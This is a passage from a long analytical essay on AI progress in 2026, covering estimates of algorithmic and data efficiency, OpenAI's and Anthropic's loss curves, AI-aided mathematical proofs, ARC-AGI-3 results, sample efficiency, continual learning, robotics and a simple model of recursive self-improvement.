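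| Patel and Han, recipes and data | 2019–2025 | 10^19 | 44 | 1.9 |

Both experiments found that better designs and training recipes produced gains of a little over 20% a year in small models. The higher rates come from adding better data or from extending the trend to large models.

The starting point matters as well. Patel and Han began with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their figures leave out the biggest gain in Gundlach's table. Gundlach's team gives the example of a series of mixture-of-experts models, identical in design, each trained with more compute than the last. Their advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of about 2.

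The choice of test affects how much progress is attributed to data. A model trained on educational text will probably do well on multiple-choice science questions, but may be no better at predicting ordinary web pages. Ho and Gundlach used loss, which can miss such an improvement, whereas Patel and Han's benchmarks may exaggerate it.

None of the three covers reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. Gundlach's team cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The researcher who wrote Epoch AI's post guesses that all improvements in methods and data together raise efficiency about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. The researcher also points out that a steady tenfold annual gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which is hard to believe because the two models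 have such similar designs.

### Counting the same progress twice

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the eight-month figure is mostly an artefact. If everyone had switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only built larger ones, Ho's method would still have recorded rapid algorithmic progress every year, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Byrnes estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He took much of this from Gundlach's paper, so it isn't independent confirmation.

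Byrnes also doubts an estimate by Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that better methods were worth perhaps a fourfold increase in compute each year. Seven years at that rate would give a factor of 16,000. Even if progress was slower at first, Byrnes thinks Amodei must believe in a factor of at least 3,000, and he can't find improvements that add up to anything close to that. He suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, and its utilisation falls from 60% to 40% and then recovers, it may record a 1.5-fold gain from better methods, even though an outsider has already counted all the new chips as growth in compute. Likewise, a company might credit its researchers for making a 4-bit format work when the chip's specifications already include the higher speed.

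As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. He suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, more efficient programs 2.5 and better data 8. He chose these numbers to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, while Amodei has a great deal.

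The distortion from scale may be small in the figures companies use internally. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies compare each new model with the previous year's methods. In the paper's invented example, last year's model used 10^25 FLOP and this year's uses 3 × 10^25. Last year's methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match this year's model, a gain of 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, the company would train a model with this year's methods on last year's budget of 10^25 FLOP. If last year's methods needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain would be 2.5. Comparing new methods with the LSTM inflates the rate far more than comparing them with last year's methods. Companies could settle the question by publishing both gains, but they haven't so far.

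### Whether the data will run out

If data drove much of the growth in capability, its supply matters. Under the Chinchilla rule, training tokens grow as the square root of compute, so if compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the text needed about doubles every year. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people had published roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable text. A developer that started from 15 trillion and doubled its data every year would reach that limit in a little over four years. Patel and Han add that frontier models may train on up to 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, which would exhaust the supply sooner.

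Stricter filtering makes the shortage of training text worse. A developer that keeps only the best tenth of its text has to repeat each page ten times to fill the same training run. Patel and Han cite evidence that training on the same text dozens of times gives worse results than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. Filtering may therefore already have given most of its benefit, at least for the largest models.

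Developers hope that synthetic data, which AI models write, will make up the difference. It clearly works for distillation, which copies an existing ability into a smaller model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the compute used to train BERT. But distillation needs a trained teacher, so it does more to explain why existing abilities get cheaper than why the best models improve.

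A model can learn something new from synthetic data if the text contains work the model couldn't have done in a single step, such as a long chain of reasoning that ends in a verified answer. Microsoft AI retrained its model on such solutions. This works best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Companies also buy new material from human experts. Surge AI, one supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025.

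Patel and Han did not test synthetic data. They see no particular reason to expect it to fail, but point out that if it did, pretraining would lose its main source of progress. The models of 2026 are some evidence that this hasn't happened yet.

### OpenAI's loss record

In the figures Pachocki published in November 2026, loss falls from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that produced major mathematical results. Perplexity, which expresses the uncertainty per token as a number of equally likely choices, fell from 2.7 to 2.5 and then to 2.1.

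Cotra and Denain, of the research nonprofit METR, fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate and takes less than one at the new rate. Their headline figure, a sevenfold speedup, depends on how one draws the lines. The range is about fourfold to tenfold, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

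Under a scaling law, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by about the same percentage each year, so the yearly drops get smaller. If that part started at 0.40 and shrank by 15% a year, it would fall by 0.060 in the first year, 0.051 in the second and 0.043 in the third. An acceleration therefore means that compute or methods improved faster than before, or that something is wrong with the measurements.

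Progress during the slow period was also uneven, so part of the acceleration is a recovery from a stall. The loss fell by 0.08 in the months between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly moved. Mowshowitz notes on Don't Worry About the Vase that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had scarcely better pretraining. The improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. From GPT-3.5 to the mathematical model, the loss fell by an average of roughly 0.06 a year, more than twice the old rate and well under half the new one.

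### A backlog released at once

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation for both the stall and the recovery. OpenAI, gw writes, is widely known to have failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, almost exactly when the line bends. OpenAI then had five or six months before GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for another large run, since these usually take three or four months. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problem, applied everything it had learned in the meantime, and used computing capacity that had built up while it was stuck.

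The size of the effect is plausible. If compute grows 4.2-fold and methods improve threefold each year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, two missed years amount to a factor of about 160 in effective compute, more than enough to halve both penalties in the scaling law fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues. The law can't be used to predict the loss on OpenAI's test, which uses different text, but a delayed jump of this kind would make that loss fall steeply.

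gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat", which seems right, since it needs no new discovery and fits what OpenAI has said. It does combine two causes, delayed scaling and delayed research. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date, and that would separate them. If all the models lay on one smooth curve, scale would explain the fall. If the 2026 models lay well below the curve of the earlier ones, better methods or data would have to explain the difference.

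By METR's reading, Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, has also fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test data, so the levels can't be compared, but the difference in shape is what one would expect if OpenAI had a backlog and Anthropic didn't. A backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic sped up too, so the two may share some causes, such as new hardware, better data or help from AI.

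### Whether AI is speeding up the work

The best evidence on AI assistance comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on unusual access to the company, estimates that scores on Anthropic's own capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR judged that AI probably drove much of this acceleration but cited no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't check that judgment, because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published version to avoid helping competitors.

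The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes begun in 2024. Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. He points out that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI assistance for that, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's progress showed no such change then, but roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, one might expect the best models overall to be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company has sped up only once.

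A third reading is that Mythos, Anthropic's larger class of model, brought a one-time jump followed by faster growth. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the points quite well. METR had argued only against a jump with no change in slope. The graph has too few models to show which reading is right. AI is probably assisting work at Anthropic, since its engineers use Claude constantly, but its effect on the pace of progress could be anything from slight to large.

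### Could the measurement be wrong?

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but reports two reasons for caution: OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and it changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The tokeniser matters because the loss is an average per token. Suppose GPT-4 predicts a 250-token passage with a loss of 0.91 per token, or 227.5 in total. A tokeniser with a larger vocabulary might divide the same passage into 230 tokens, and a model that predicted the passage equally well would then have a loss of 0.99. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, GPT-4o was better than its loss suggests, and the record understates progress before 2026, making the old slope too flat. But this wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokeniser changed again.

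The choice of test text is a bigger worry. It comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so a developer could lower the loss just by increasing the share of code in the training data. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from this kind of adjustment. If the test set includes AI-written code, newer models might also predict it better because it resembles their own output. Either effect could lower the loss without making a model much better at anything else. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that the improvement was real, but they also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, so they can't show how much of it came from pretraining.

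### Steady scores from a changing mix

Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index has a break in its trend in early 2026. If pretraining sped up so much then, one would expect scores on general tests to have started rising faster at the same time.

Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December 2026, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Models differ both in how well they predict tokens and in how effectively they use a large number of output tokens. Both indexes let a model write as much as it needs, so either ability can raise its score. As Techkoll summarises the argument, the balance between the two abilities in OpenAI's models has changed over time. On this account, better use of tokens raised the scores while the loss was flat, and better prediction may have contributed some of the gains since.

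This fits the earlier comparison of GPT-4o with o3, in which the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. Evaluators could test it by limiting every model to a short answer. The scores should then be flatter before 2026 and rise faster afterwards. If the scores still showed no break, the fall in OpenAI's loss would look more like a peculiarity of its code.

Epoch AI has looked for an earlier break in the trend and found that the pace on its main index more than doubled when reasoning models arrived. But its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on one of four measures, which uses WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. If so, at least part of the acceleration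 on the other measures depended on what developers chose to train for.

The lack of a new break in the trend in 2026 could also be due to the limits of the tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. When the best models solve nearly every task in a set, further improvement barely changes their scores, so an acceleration could look like a straight line.

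Capability growth was not slowing by any of these measures at the end of 2026, but steeply rising compute contributed to it. If Gundlach's team is right, a halt in compute growth would also reduce the gains from better methods, because the largest of those gains grew with scale. The gains from data that Patel and Han measured don't depend on scale in the same way, since they appeared in small models trained with a fixed budget. But they may not be enough to sustain progress in large models, which seem to benefit least from cleaner text.

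## Whether today's systems learn and generalise as people do

Models can improve on most tests and still lack something that skilled work requires. Critics most often say that models can't produce new ideas, solve unfamiliar puzzles, learn from little experience, learn on the job or handle physical objects.

When a system fails at a task, it helps to know whether it lacks the ability or is only unreliable. A system that succeeds in a hundred of a thousand attempts is unreliable, but if it never succeeds, it probably lacks the ability. Reinforcement learning can improve reliability, but it does little for tasks the model never gets right.

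### New results in mathematics and physics

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, so the problem was a fair test of novelty, set in advance.

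Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had found a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the code and confirmed the proof the next day.

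Alpöge contributed a good deal. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he recalls finding two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting and guiding Claude to the matching situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". One obstacle was that an older proof of a related theorem uses repeated roots, which have no obvious counterpart among whole numbers. Prompted by the ideas from the simplified setting, the pair considered imitating repeated roots with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested a length for the chain that Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians. He writes that there were tens of such moments but describes only this one. His timeline runs for less than six weeks, from an OpenAI result of 6 October to the proof of a more general version of the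 hypothesis.

Marcus draws a narrower conclusion in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026). He argues that current AI could not have produced the proof alone, and that the proof depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people built over many years. Biology and business have nothing similar. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which led to little outside chess.

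An earlier attempt supports his view that guidance was needed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how, in August, a staff member simply challenged an unreleased Claude model to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis. But Claude may also have improved between August and November, so nobody can say exactly how much Alpöge's guidance helped.

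Other results needed much less direction. OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written manuscripts in October. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Retraction Watch counted solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. The model could produce new mathematics, and 9% is a remarkable share of problems that mathematicians had left open, but nobody could have relied on it to solve a particular one.

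In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, using 10,000 agents that wrote 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. In *Noam Brown*, an interview with the OpenAI researcher of that name, Patel (2026) estimates that this equals 4,000 years of full-time human thinking. People had already done important groundwork in the area. According to Scientific American, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used Anthropic's models to work on a rival proof, following an approach devised by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

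On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The statement compares two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each has about 2.4 × 10^18 terms. A shortcut reduces the determinant to a few thousand steps, but the proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. How far people steered the work is less clear here, but two companies succeeded at about the same time, so the result probably didn't depend on one person's exceptional guidance.

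*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on theoretical physics, without a famous problem or a gifted collaborator. The model was given 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. It got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3. The team had first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors. People chose the questions and made them precise, which is often a large part of research. But most of theoretical physics has no equivalent of mathlib, so the result counts against Marcus's suggestion that such ability depends on a special library.

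Some mathematicians and philosophers think it matters more that people don't understand these proofs than that no human wrote them. Nobody has read the whole Riemann proof, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people understanding. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it doesn't show that the system failed to find something new. Some AI proofs are also less opaque. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had already unpacked an AI proof of a weaker statement by October.

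Familiar ingredients are therefore closing the gap in novelty, at least where a computer or an expert can check the answer. Brown describes using many agents as another way to apply more computation to reasoning. It is harder to test whether a model can choose the right question, and in most of these results people chose the question.

### Unfamiliar puzzles and games

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles tasks it has not practised. In ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of the private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this year's best solved 91.25%. All the winning programs can run offline, so they don't depend on a company's largest model.

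ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports that in the spring GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved the benchmark under some test conditions.

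ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two arrangements. In the standard one, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, the surrounding software also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it gets too long. The table shows four of the six settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Score with notes only | Score with reasoning preserved | Rounded cost with notes only | Rounded cost with reasoning preserved |
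|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |

GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with its reasoning preserved. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the earlier near-perfect score to the surrounding software. That seems only partly right, because ARC Prize describes the software as managing memory, while Astra still has to work out the rules of each game.

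The comparison with people is closer than the scores suggest. The human score of 100% means that at least some people can solve each game. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that only two participants finished all six levels of the game sp80. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. At maximum effort with its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected action counts to keep separating people from machines, because they show how much experience a player needs.

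People are still much cheaper than Astra. Participants earned about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra's 99.9% run cost at least $139 per game. This minimum divides the run's total cost by all 135 games in the benchmark, although the run covered only some of them.

Astra's method also interests the critics. It described each game in its own compact notation, with entries for objects, rules and planned moves. When testers let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for fighting and for predicting guards' movements. Marcus has long argued for explicit symbolic models of the world, and he feels vindicated. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) he calls the robustness of this ability "THE key question". ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent called Tycho that solved all the public games in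 July, for $2,986, using a world model written as a program. Its makers could study those games beforehand, so that score is weaker evidence, but it shows how much an existing model can gain when it is able to write down rules and test them.

The speed of the change suggests that models were missing less than the spring scores implied. No new principle explains the change. Better memory was part of the remedy, and Astra writes its notation in ordinary tokens, although its programs do move some of the reasoning outside the network. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on similar games.

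ARC Prize doesn't call the result proof of AGI, because the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) says users were reporting faults in the model even as it reached 100%. In late November, Patel still maintained that people master new video games much faster than AI does. That is no longer true of the ARC-AGI-3 games, though it may be true of long, fast-moving commercial ones.

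### How much experience learning takes

By the age of about 12, a child has heard something like 100 million words. A large model may train on 20 trillion tokens, as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra did. The ratio is:

20,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 200,000

Most tokens are a little shorter than a word, which lowers the ratio somewhat. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates a ratio closer to a million by comparing the 200 million tokens a person encounters before adulthood with training sets of up to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

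These ratios compare different achievements, since the child learns one or two languages and some everyday knowledge, while the model also learns law, organic chemistry and dozens of programming languages. The BabyLM Challenge offers a fairer comparison by limiting models to at most 100 million words of training text. Its organisers report that the 2023 winners scored higher than models trained on trillions of words in its tests, which covered grammar and fairly simple language tasks. Models can evidently learn a language's grammar without trillions of words, though a large model's other abilities may require far more text than grammar does.

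A person also starts a new task with a lot of relevant experience. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues changed the graphics of a simple video game so that ladders, keys and monsters no longer looked like what they were. The average time people took to finish the game rose from about 2 minutes to more than 20. Much of their apparent speed at learning came from already knowing what such objects do.

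Some of this knowledge could come from evolution, which is how Amodei explains the difference in data. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. Its 3 billion base pairs amount to about 750 MB at two bits each, while a leading model takes up terabytes. Only 1% to 2% of those base pairs code for proteins. Evolution could still have supplied a good learning method and set of rewards, but then people would have a better way of learning than today's systems.

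Another objection is that a child also sees, hears and touches. Patel estimates that counting this sensory data would raise the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language and are just as intelligent, as are people born blind. Sensory data therefore can't explain most of the difference.

Size might explain more, because the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections and larger models need less data. The scaling law puts a limit on this. When a developer divides compute in the best way, the penalties for limited size and limited data are about equal. A model of infinite size would have no size penalty, so it could reach the same loss with twice the data penalty. In the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, that reduces the data needed by a factor of

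2^(1/0.366) ≈ 6.6

Patel gets about 10 from the original Chinchilla constants. Dividing 200,000 by 6.6 leaves a ratio of about 30,000. Developers can also reuse text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) found that up to four passes over the same text work almost as well as new text. If the two reductions multiplied, the ratio would still be about 7,500.

The more telling comparison is between a trained model and an educated adult, each learning something new. Patel points out that developers hire hundreds of experts for a single skill, such as turning old documents into polished Word files, and that a model may attempt each practice problem hundreds or thousands of times. An adult doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, and a student might do each problem only once or twice. Breadth and earlier experience don't explain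 this difference, since the model already has plenty of both.

Models learn quickly from text in front of them, and Astra's play shows that they can learn a small game from fewer actions than most people need. They are inefficient in training, where Patel sees little progress over the past few years. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training extremely large networks on small, varied and carefully filtered data sets, with very large steps. The essay suggests that this would push the network towards general rules and leave it little chance to memorise. The method would count as an upgrade by the rule used here, because it keeps gradient descent, but its benefit is so far a hypothesis.

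The inefficiency may not matter much for common tasks, because a company can spend millions of dollars teaching a model to prepare accounts and spread the cost over billions of uses. It matters for work that is rare, new or specific to one employer, where nobody has thousands of examples.

### Learning on the job

A developer could in principle update a model's weights after every day's work. The main difficulty is interference. The same weights affect many answers, so an update that improves one can make others worse.

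Suppose a unit has two inputs with weights 1 and 1, and has learned to give 2 when both inputs are 1. It now has to learn to give 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Gradient descent on the new example raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second unchanged, because the second input is zero. The unit now gives the right answer for the new example, but gives 4 for the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would give the right answer for both, and training on both examples together would find them.

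Pretraining provides such a mixture, but a model that learns only from today's work doesn't get one. Its developer can replay old examples alongside the new ones, but this takes extra computation and requires keeping the old data. Another remedy is to change fewer weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts and then tested it on other questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% when they updated all the parameters, and by 71% when they used a popular method that trains a small add-on. When they used a model with a large table of memory entries and changed only the entries that the new facts used unusually heavily, the score fell by 11% and the model learned just as much.

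That is real progress on forgetting, but recalling facts is much simpler than becoming a better editor. Networks can also lose the capacity to learn, as Dohare and Sutton's experiments showed. Even if both problems were solved, a model would still need a way to identify which of the day's events were worth learning from, and most jobs provide no reliable score. Giving each user a complete model would also require more hardware, because a single reading of the parameters could no longer serve many users. Small add-ons to a shared model avoid most of this extra hardware. For an 8,000 × 8,000 matrix with 64 million weights, an add-on made of an 8,000 × 16 and a 16 × 8,000 matrix has only 256,000 weights.

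Developers have mostly avoided these problems by giving models longer contexts and letting them write notes. Both can replace a worker's memory of facts, instructions and past decisions. For example, a note that a client dislikes slow openings will help the next time a model edits a video for that client. Notes don't replace practice as well, because a person who has edited a hundred videos makes many small judgments that they can't put into words, and a model can't write notes about things it hasn't noticed.

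ARC Prize's 2026 comparison is useful here because the same model, Astra, played under both conditions. With only its notes, Astra scored 36 percentage points lower at maximum effort and 80 points lower at low effort. The notes evidently left out much that it later needed. Much of what looked like an inability to master new games was therefore a memory problem, and longer reasoning made up for only part of it.

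The ARC contests also show a way to change the parameters without lasting damage. Several leading entries in 2024 trained a model briefly on each puzzle's examples and discarded the changes before the next puzzle. Faisal attributes this year's progress partly to similar adaptation during the test. Discarding the changes prevents forgetting, but it also means the model can't use what it learned from earlier puzzles.

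Familiar ingredients are thus closing the gap within a single task by giving the model more and better memory. But none of these experiments shows a model steadily improving at a job over several months. Larger contexts might produce that improvement, as Amodei expects, or it might require parameter updates that no one has yet made work at that scale. Until one of these approaches succeeds, a model that its developer must retrain to master an unfamiliar job lacks an ability that new employees have.

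### The physical world

General-purpose language models can now control robots, though not dependably. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes.

If Astra reached that average by succeeding about six times in ten at every task, it would mainly lack reliability, and reinforcement learning in simulation would have plenty of successes to reward. If it always succeeded at six tasks and almost never at the other four, it would lack some abilities altogether. A score for each task would distinguish the two cases far better than the average does. Simulation also leaves out some of the difficulties of real objects, such as worn parts and unexpected friction.

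Results from factories are more reliable but narrower. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The robot can clearly do the task, but if it handled one part a minute, it would still fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift, and someone would have to correct those failures.

Software seems to limit robots more than hardware does. Patel observes that a person can learn to operate almost any humanoid or robot arm by remote control within hours, so the hardware can already do much more than current software makes it do. Millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not yet produced a robot that can do complex, open-ended work. The comparison is unfair as a measure of learning speed, because the operator has spent a lifetime using hands and eyes, but an employer would care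 only about whether the person or the robot can do the job.

Robots are becoming more skilled with the present ingredients, since Google builds its robot models on the Gemini language models and Astra was not made specially for robots. They improve fastest when the task is narrow or they can practise in a simulator. Unfamiliar physical work remains much harder, and every failed attempt on a real robot takes time and may break something.

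## Whether AI systems can find the missing advances themselves

If general intelligence needs further inventions, such as a way for a model to keep learning while in use, AI systems may find some of them. The argument that they could do so quickly relies on a feedback loop, often called recursive self-improvement, in which better models do more research and that research produces still better models. In principle the loop needs no new chips, because a more efficient method lets the same chips train a stronger model or run more copies of the current one. But the gains can just as easily shrink with each round as grow.

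### A model of the feedback loop

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a laboratory needs half as much compute for the same result, so it can run twice as many AI researchers and research goes twice as fast. But researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each further doubling takes more work than the last. Let r be the number of doublings in efficiency that come from doubling all the research done so far. Each doubling of efficiency then leads to r more, and

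time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/r) / 2

The top of the fraction is the extra research the next doubling needs, and the bottom is the gain in research speed. With r = 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much research from a workforce twice as fast, so it takes 0.71 times as long. With r = 0.5, it needs four times as much research and takes twice as long. If the first doubling takes a year:

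| r | First three doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17.0 | 25 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 12, 10.4, 9.1 | 5.8 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6.0 | 3.3 years |

For r = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months. No program can be infinitely efficient, so r would eventually have to fall below 1. The practical question is how many doublings come before that.

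Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a more general model with the same kind of tipping point. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest about 9%. Because the index has been rising by 14 points a year, reaching the tipping point would require research productivity to grow about sevenfold a year, whereas 9% per point gives 3.3-fold growth. They think the effect is getting stronger, but people's reports of their own productivity are a weak basis for the 9% estimate.

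Making a model more efficient also does not necessarily give it an ability it lacks. A model that costs a thousandth as much to train may still forget last week's accounts. Cunningham's team similarly distinguishes narrow from broad capabilities, since AI could become very good at optimising AI research benchmarks without improving much at other work.

### Choosing experiments well

Researchers get more from a fixed stock of chips if they choose their experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting pretraining data or modelling human preferences. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100. The study also recruited 24 human experts, who had the same coding model and the same limits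 but couldn't use AI to design experiments. Models were compared with the best human attempt at each task.

The score is the compute the best expert needed to reach a result, divided by the compute the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours of compute and the model needed 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of which was salary. The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

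The quality of the models' final results, measured against the experts' results, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no similar acceleration. Models now reach good solutions much sooner, but their best solutions are improving at the same rate as before. Speed matters for the feedback loop, but a missing advance would be a result that earlier models couldn't reach at all.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for originality by having a model classify 540 of the final submissions. None contained a structural component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts invented nothing either, so forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something that beats a good combination of known methods.

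More worryingly, Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54 on four tasks where the models could no longer see how their work would be scored. With so few tasks the drop isn't statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison had been able to see their scores. Still, real research seldom comes with a clear measure of success. In the strongest human attempts, people first checked how much the score varied between identical runs, so that they could ignore improvements small enough to be chance. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did this, and a laboratory that mistook chance for progress in a small run could waste a large run trying to build on it.

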